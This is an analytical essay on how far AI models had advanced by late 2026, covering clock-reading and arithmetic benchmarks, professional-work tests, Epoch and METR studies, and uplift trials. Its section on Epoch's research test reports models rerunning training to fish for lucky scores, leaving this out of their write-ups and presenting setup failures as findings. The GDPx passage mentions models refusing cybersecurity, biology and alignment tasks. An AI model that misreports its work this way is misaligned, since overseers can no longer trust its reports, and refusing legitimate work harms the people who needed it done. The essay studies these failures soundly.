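Safar has expanded and re-run the test since the launch, so the first and last rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol Max led in September, but those results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. On these figures, models have closed most of the gap in a year, though the best still misreads one clock in three. In 2025 the best model also made much larger errors than people did, with a median of an hour compared with three minutes.

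Misreading the hour hand can produce an error of an hour. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, breaks the task into finding the hands, judging where they point and translating that into a time. The hour hand causes trouble in the second step. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the label. The hour hand stops well short of the numerals, so a model has to extend its line outwards, and accuracy falls sharply. The same problem may occur with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges, which would matter to anyone who wants a model to monitor machinery.

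Reasoning seems to have made clock reading worse for a while. On the winter leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. The versions differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the only cause. ClockBench hypothesizes that the task requires reasoning about the image itself, which reasoning in words cannot replace. The "Max" in the September leader's name suggests that it ran at a high reasoning setting, so the problem was probably specific to Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.

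It is less clear what has improved. Illingworth points out that clock reading is ideal for targeted training because each clock has a right answer and anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that such training raises scores, but raises the question of whether models learn to tell the time or only to recognise particular arrangements of hands. It tests this by changing a dial's appearance without moving the pointer and checking whether the model's internal representation of the reading stays the same. This gives researchers a way to check Kruer's worry about narrow training. If the gain from 13% to 67% came from practice on clocks, models may not have improved at reading pressure gauges.

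Clock-reading scores also depend heavily on which clocks are used. GPT-4o scored 5% on ClockBench, but The Decoder reports that it scored 54.8% in an earlier Chinese study on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. The 50.1% in the AI Index comes from one set of deliberately awkward clock faces, and models would probably do better on an ordinary wall clock.

### Arithmetic with a useless detail

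Irrelevant remarks can also mislead models on text-only problems, another well-known failure. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes how Apple researchers added such remarks to simple word problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but someone misled by the remark would subtract five and get 185. All the models Apple tested did substantially worse with such remarks added.

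School word problems rarely contain a number that the pupil should ignore, so a model trained on thousands of them could do well by using every number given. That would explain both the high scores on the original problems and the lower scores when an irrelevant detail was added.

The Apple results date from 2025 at the latest, and the evidence on current models is indirect. Only three of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam concern arithmetic, compared with 13 on obeying constraints. The exam kept only questions that at least one model from the spring of 2026 got wrong, so the small number suggests that models rarely failed at simple arithmetic by then, unless the team wrote fewer such questions. The exam's variants also apply Apple's method more broadly, changing a question's surface details while keeping its logic. GPT-6.2 Astra made no errors in at least 92% of families, which would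 be unlikely if small changes still affected it as much as they did the models Apple tested. A direct retest would be easy to run, and it would be more convincing with new problems because Apple's kiwi problem is now well known.

### Easy failures since 2024

In a study published in *Nature* in September 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models, up to GPT-4, on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The larger models were better overall but still failed some easy items, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking the answers. The newer models were also more likely to give wrong answers to questions that older ones had avoided.

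The study came out in the same month as OpenAI's o1, so it describes the generation before reasoning models. Since then the failures have become much rarer, at least in text. For example, GPT-6 Astra gets near-perfect scores on false-belief stories and lookups without written reasoning. The best models now get 96% to 98% on a set of questions chosen because other models had failed them.

The study's practical conclusion has held up better than its figures. Astra still failed at least once in about one family in thirteen, on questions that nearly anyone would call easy. Rare errors also add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, a chain of 23 steps is more likely to fail than succeed. Users can now rely on a model for most easy text questions, but its counts of objects in photographs still need checking.

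### Hand-picked questions and human slips

Humanity's First Exam excludes questions that every model got right, so it cannot show how often models fail at easy questions in general. The share of candidate questions that this filter removed would be a better guide to that than any score on the test.

The filter was lenient, however. Five models tried each candidate four times, and a single error in those 20 attempts was enough to keep it. Even if every attempt had a 99% chance of success, 18% of candidates would have been kept. Many of the questions may therefore be ones that models nearly always answer correctly. None of the GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 models was used in the selection, and the seeds that went through it make up only a quarter of the prompts. The selection probably lowered the spring models' scores most, and it matters less for comparisons among the newer models.

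It will matter more for comparisons over time. Rojas reports that Kaggle, which hosts the exam, is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes, and that the winning entries should help shape later versions of the exam. A lower score on a later version would therefore not be evidence that models had got worse.

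People also make mistakes on these tasks. Faisal reports that every seed in the final set had correct answers from at least three of four human raters, and that the raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. The best models were more accurate by six or seven percentage points. If the raters' mistakes were random, a person with their accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families, far below Astra's 92.4%. The raters answered only once, so nobody knows whether their mistakes were random, but many people would fail to get all 16 right.

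Some of the raters' errors may have been disagreements with the official answer. For example, a mug with a faint wisp of steam could count either way. Astra's errors were confined to about a dozen families, so a few disputed answers would explain a good part of them. Outsiders can check only the 112 public prompts.

Even so, I think the problem remains, because human slips are easier to catch. If one clerk misreads a gauge, a second clerk will probably read it correctly, but a second copy of the same model may well misread it in the same way. Even a different model from the same company may not help. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, four GPT models that OpenAI presents as distinct products gave the same wrong answer, so a subscriber who switched between them for a second opinion would not have discovered the mistake.

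## Whether the gains reach professional work and judgement

Most of the tasks on which models have made their clearest gains have one right answer. Much professional work depends instead on someone's judgement, as when a client accepts an architect's drawings or sends them back, or an editor decides that a research note has missed the point. Naam and Kruer both expect models to have advanced much less in this kind of work. The most direct way to test this is to give models the work and have the people who normally judge it decide whether the results are good enough.

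That takes a lot of skilled labour, so there are few such tests, and most are small. The leading scores from autumn 2026 range from about 19% to over 80%, depending on the test.

### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in 23 fields that include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human graders compare this work with the professional's, and the agent gets credit only if a reasonable client would find its version at least as good.

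When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from the same autumn, scored about 21% each. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise since 2025 or the lead over the other two models.

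People still cite the old figure. On 8 November 2026, the day before Anthropic published the new score, a reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) cited the 2.5% as evidence of how far agents were from doing paid work.

According to the same comment, the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the 2025 failures, and incomplete or in an unusable form in another 35.7%. The second kind of failure looks easier to fix, since an agent can learn to check that a file opens and that nothing is missing. But such fixes cannot account for the whole rise, so the agents must also have got better at the work itself. If every incomplete or malformed delivery of 2025 had instead been good enough to pass, the best score would have been about 37%, and many of those deliveries would surely have failed on quality once they were complete.

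This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models have improved only on tasks that can be checked automatically, because no program can decide whether a client would accept an animation. But each project starts from a brief, so a person has already decided what was worth making and described it well enough for a stranger to bid on. Kruer argued that writing such specifications is the hard part in most fields, and the index doesn't test it.

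### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on jobs with less guidance. In February its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart describe the organisation's wider follow-up trial, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

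Epoch graded the results with rubrics that listed the points on which it would assess an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. In October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on designing informative experiments or interpreting them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

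Epoch ran another round in November with newer models. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's general capability index. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved a lot in a few weeks, while OpenAI's hardly improved. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

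No model passed any task, partly because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing tasks that models can do makes the test understate their abilities. Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work. Because they also set the test's standard, their reliance on AI for this step is the best evidence in the exercise that it can take over a piece of real work.

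### What 65% of a rubric is worth

Hong and colleagues call a 65% score "still a failed task" and say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. They warn against reading the score as two-thirds of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easier items. In the research tasks, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

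Arithmetic supports the warning. Imagine a task with 20 rubric items, all equally hard and independent of one another.

| Share of items a model meets on average | Chance that it meets all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real rubric items are neither equally hard nor independent, so the exact figures don't apply to Epoch's tasks, but the pattern probably does. A model's average score can rise from 65% to 82% while it still fails nearly every task, and a later rise from 95% to 99% can make it fit to do the job alone. Fable 5.2 has a higher average but passed no task, as one would expect of a model partway through that progression. This result also fits Mollick's idea that a bottleneck can hide progress until somebody removes it.

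Whether a 65% draft is useful in the meantime depends on how long it takes to check and repair. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to do a task alone. A draft that takes two hours to check and three to fix saves half the time. But if the fault is in the design of an experiment, the employee may have to run the whole experiment again, and the draft has only added the hours spent checking it. Both drafts get the same score, so the score is a poor guide to how much time people save. That has to be measured by watching them work.

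Epoch's standard is also demanding. Managers routinely send back new employees' first drafts, and "rejected or revised" covers everything from a useless report to one that needs a clearer opening paragraph. The models also had only one attempt and couldn't ask what the editor wanted, as a new employee could. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore be ignorance of Epoch's habits. This objection is weaker for the graphics task, where the models had plenty of examples of the house style.

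I would treat 65% as a failure if the aim is to hand over the task, but I don't think it helps in judging whether a model can write a useful first draft.

### Why professional tests give such different scores

Several companies have built larger tests of professional work.

| Test | Tasks | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
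| Epoch AI's own work | 11 tasks in October | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 82% of rubric items |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |

GDPx is a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says the firm worked with 14 specialised data suppliers on tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance, biology and quantitative trading. When GDPx was released on 1 November, Opus 5.5 had the highest score, at 12%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

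APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, overlaps with GDPx in covering investment banking and corporate law, and its agents use ordinary office software. Its top score is about four times as high as GDPx's, most likely because the two companies chose tasks of different difficulty. SemiAnalysis advertises how hard GDPx is and wanted the first scores to be low enough that the test could still distinguish between future models. Quoting only one of these tests could therefore make AI seem either nearly ready for law firm work or nearly useless for it.

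Scoring rules also affect the results. By default, GDPx gives tasks in law and finance either full marks or none. Safety filters lower some scores too, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible. A biology company can't use a model that refuses its task, but the refusal is poor evidence that the model couldn't have done the work.

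The top model differs from test to test. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks but 2.9 points below it on GDPx. The GDPx gap is equivalent to about six of the 206 tasks, too few to settle the order. On APEX-Agents, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, below Sonnet 5.5, but each score has a margin of nearly five points either way and the ranges overlap, so their order is also unsettled.

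Researchers also disagree about which fields to test. Kan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam*, another test meant to cover many kinds of work, for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Its makers argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields, and that many tasks are already not worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. That is a sensible way to follow the strongest models, but measuring how much of the economy's work AI can do requires the broader selection, including dull and badly paid work.

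Operating the software is no longer the main obstacle in this work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the earlier desktop test, at roughly 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes a task. An agent that can fill in forms and update customer records will usually be able to open the right spreadsheet for a consulting task, but that doesn't mean it will use the contents well.

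### Judging research

METR has tried some tasks that specify less than a client's brief or a rubric would. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work relevant to whether AI could take over AI research. One task was to design a new evaluation that METR could use, and METR's researchers scored the proposals.

Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The headline of Faisal's account says AI failed the "judgment test", though the article also reports the borderline result. These findings can both be true if the bar is competent work, since a competent evaluation may still not be useful. On that reading, the models have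 improved noticeably in a year but have yet to design an evaluation that METR's staff consider useful.

In another task, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can calculate the right score for an argument, so the standard has to come from human opinion. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

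METR had only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR can draw a curve for software from results on more than 200 tasks, but for judgement it has little more than two data points, one from last year and one from this year.

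Models do less well on a narrower test. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experts labelled the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models were asked to choose between them. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *TASTE* estimates that a human would agree 77% of the time.

Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in most trials, so the best model's result was only weak evidence that it could do better than guess. Three months later, Wang (2026) reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other models scored near chance. Unless Astra's score was below about 40%, it is consistent with guessing and doesn't show that Astra prefers bad research. The newer models showed no visible improvement in choosing between research proposals,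 although scores on paid freelance work roughly doubled over the same period.

Disagreement among the experts can explain only a little of the low scores. If each label is one expert's view, and experts agree with one another 77% of the time because each picks the truly better proposal 87% of the time, then even a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels. A model that matched 60% of them would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time, still far below the experts' 87%.

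### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI also tested whether models could carry a research project from the first idea to a result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper. Epoch asked each to invent a new method for post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction, and to beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

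Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have been copied from methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

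Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better results. Training involves randomness, so repeated runs of the same method give slightly different scores. If those scores typically vary by one point around their average, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above it, even though the method hasn't improved. Both models acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model in training. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

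The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the older work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that little in the write-ups was directly untrue, but a reader would not have learned from them that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so they needed less originality, but they still didn't match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't say it was doing this, though it had searched the code it was given for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's full text, and that model fell short of the paper's result too. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with a new one, which is surprising in systems that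 can finish week-long programming tasks.

The comparison is harsh on the models in one respect, because Epoch picked a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail, and a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain or less. The experiment also had only one target. It is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably produce a publishable advance, but weak evidence that they are worse at it than an average researcher. The misleading reports are a problem regardless of the comparison, and would get a researcher into trouble. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

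### Errors the models do not catch

The clearest mistake in these tests occurred when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models for Epoch. It set too low a limit on how much the models could write, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented those empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do.

A person might easily make the first error. The second is stranger, because an experienced researcher who saw more than a fifth of runs fail would suspect a fault in the setup. Astra could have found the fault by opening a few of the empty runs and seeing that each had stopped at the limit. Instead, it treated the surprising failure rate as a discovery, and the resulting report would have looked sound but been wrong in its main point.

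Other failures in these tests also involve judging what is important. The *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports that the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On an open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in hard tasks. Hong found in November that models doing research tasks had trouble picking out the key findings. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its own style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart no longer communicated anything, while a human designer produced a clean and simple one. Mollick's overlong research paper has the same fault.

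Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This is odd, because software agents became useful in large part through their ability to try again after failing. The difference may be that a programming agent can use a failed test to detect a mistake. A weak research plan produces no error message, so the model has to identify what is missing on its own, which the models Epoch tested apparently seldom did. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its draft is unlikely to solve the problem.

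Poor self-criticism doesn't explain all of this. Astra seems not to have realised that its limit had caused the empty runs, but Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were fishing for luck and made them anyway. Owen and Bye can't tell how far the inflated scores came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. More time and a checklist might help a model that doesn't notice its mistakes, but companies have to use training and supervision to correct one that notices them and leaves them out of its report.

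The difference matters little to an employer, who can't trust the report in either case. Someone has to check both the runs behind the finding and the runs that were discarded. Tests can do much of that checking on a coding task, but a research task needs a person who could have done the research, and the employer was usually hoping to save that person's time.

### How far the graders can be trusted

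All these results depend on the opinions of human graders, who may be wrong or inconsistent. *TASTE* estimates that people match an expert's choice between two research proposals only 77% of the time, so a single expert's verdict on a single piece of work is weak evidence of its quality. Averages over many tasks are much more reliable, which is a reason to put more weight on the 240 freelance projects than on Epoch's 11 tasks or METR's handful.

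On the Remote Labor Index, graders accepted only 2.5% of the best 2025 agent's projects, so they can't have accepted more than about that share by mistake. If they have kept to the same standard since, random leniency can't explain a score of 41.3%.

Better work may mislead graders in a way that the crude work of 2025 did not, because a structural error in a handsome set of drawings is much harder to spot than a missing file. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, notes written with GPT-4 earned higher marks for coherence even when they recommended the wrong brand. Some of the 99 accepted projects may contain similar faults, which a real client would discover only when using the work. The professional's version may have them too, so it isn't clear which way hidden faults would bias the comparison.

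Epoch's graders had a different problem, since they were marking work that might one day replace their own, which could make them strict. But they gave up the chart task when a model could do it, and they rated Fable 5.2 well above its rival even though a general index rated the two equal.

Companies would like to replace such graders with models, which are cheaper and don't tire, but the results so far are discouraging. A model that rates its own output above better human work would give high marks to the drafts that Epoch's staff sent back, and one that judges research proposals no better than chance can't be used to select them. This weakness also limits training. To train a model on research plans, a company still needs people with better judgement than the model, who can read only a limited number of plans.

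## What use inside companies and by developers shows

Researchers have to study people doing their own jobs to measure how much time a model saves in daily use, because graders can't judge that from finished work, even if they can decide whether the work is good enough. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their staff use agents, and METR has timed developers working with and without AI.

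### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks from the company's staff without human intervention. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. These task lengths are also estimates, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes.

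Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. This gap partly conflicts with the idea that models do best where a computer can check the answer, since a program can test such code. But the code also has to be fast and work within a large private system that the model probably learned little about in training.

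*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. These figures measure activity, so an agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to them as one that succeeds.

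OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and in interviews staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, although they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

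Agents succeed more often when a person can step in. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

The mix of tasks has changed since March, so the success rate may have risen partly because researchers learned what to delegate, as well as because the models improved. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributed.

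Google released similar internal data in October with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of the company's own AI research while people stay involved, but has not significantly sped up the process from end to end.

### Testing Naam's thirty-fold gap

Naam's claim that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work rests on this internal data. He compared it with estimates that convert a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index into a METR time horizon. For matching models at an 80% success rate, he found that the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best model of 1 September, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

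The figure is only 12 minutes, even though agents finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, mostly because it uses an 80% success threshold. The last two columns of the table come from drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using the midpoint of each task-length range on a logarithmic scale.

| Month in 2026 | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
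|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | About 2 hours 10 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to what Naam's ratios imply. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points, so the curve reaches 80% only for very short tasks. That 80% level is well outside the range of the two success rates the curve is based on.

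The choice of threshold matters even more for growth. On these curves, the 80% length grew by about 30% in seven months, while the 50% length grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. Naam also used the 80% threshold in finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. Curves through two points are rough, but these suggest agents improved a lot on long tasks and may have become only slightly more dependable on short ones.

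The ratios of 133 and 177 compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google observed internally, so the models being compared differ. The 26.7-hour estimate is also high by METR's measurements. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 63 minutes in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would have brought that to about four hours by September. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare similar models.

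The tasks match less well, because METR's have clear goals, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible, such as a speed-up that doesn't exist. Naam lists this among critics' objections. If one in ten of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, excluding them would raise the October figure at 80% success from 16 minutes to 26.

METR also times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the project. If that person works three times as fast as a newcomer, a task that OpenAI estimates at one hour would take three hours by METR's measure, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to 11-fold.

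The standards of success differ too. OpenAI counts a task as a failure if anyone has to step in, even with one sentence of correction. METR's agents get no help either, but a program marks most of their work and may accept things a colleague would send back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note on this problem in SWE-bench, where many changes that pass the tests would not be accepted into the real software. On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers probably don't give agents tasks they expect them to fail, which would raise the internal success rates and mean the true gap is larger than it appears.

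Part of the gap remains even so. In November's results from Kinniment and colleagues, the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take people about a working week, roughly 18 times the two hours or so inside OpenAI. Naam is right that a manager shouldn't read a time horizon as the length of job that an agent can take over. But the ratio of 33 is a poor measure of how far benchmarks overstate ability, because it depends heavily on the success threshold and on how each organisation estimates human time.

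### Developers with and without AI

The companies' figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR's developer trials were designed to measure that. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. Boston Consulting Group's consultants had worked 25% faster with the weaker GPT-4 in 2023, but they were doing made-up tasks chosen to suit the model, while METR's developers were changing software they already knew well.

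METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in a February update.

| Developers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

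Both new intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR also considers the new results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

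A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves a developer no time on three tasks but cuts a fourth from 20 hours to two. If the developer leaves out the fourth, the trial will find that AI has no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble reporting how long the task had taken. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw figures.

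The change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be credited to better models alone, because developers had also started using agents such as Claude Code and had more practice with AI. The 18% figure also comes from only ten people.

Researchers can ask people how much AI helps them instead of making them work without it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. Their median answers put the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large, and its 2025 trial had already shown that such estimates can be badly wrong.

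People also change what they do once they have AI. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes between AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work. An analyst who used to make two charts a week might now make twenty. She may make each chart ten times as fast, but if the extra eighteen were worth much, she would probably have made some of them before. The value of her work has risen, but by much less than ten times.

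### The same task with two models

In November, METR tried a design that avoids most of these problems. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further). Each person had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

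Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so fewer people had a reason to stay away. Participants also couldn't choose tasks that suited the model. Because METR assigned the models at random, neither group should have been systematically more skilled or more practised. Researchers can therefore attribute the difference to the models, which they can't do with the company figures or the earlier trials.

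The pilot doesn't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without any AI. If Opus 4.6 already saved them time, the gain over working without AI would be larger than 1.8 times. The eight hours counted only active human work, not time when only agents were running, so the project may have taken longer from start to finish. METR describes notes like this one as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

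It was also a single task, with a result a timer could measure. Fable 5 might have helped much less if participants had needed to decide which part of a research project was worth speeding up.

### Research speed at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the company's research as a whole. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

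METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's capability index, but the figure depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says one possible explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. The estimate still surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

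It is even harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guesses about 80%, which means that if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. But the assessment had no control group, so nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without its models. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

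Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Weighted by how long the work would take people, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings for the index, which is a weakness because Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own output.

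Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". They also keep outsiders from checking METR's conclusions. Publishing the evidence might not have settled whether those conclusions are right, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe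 from the mid-July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

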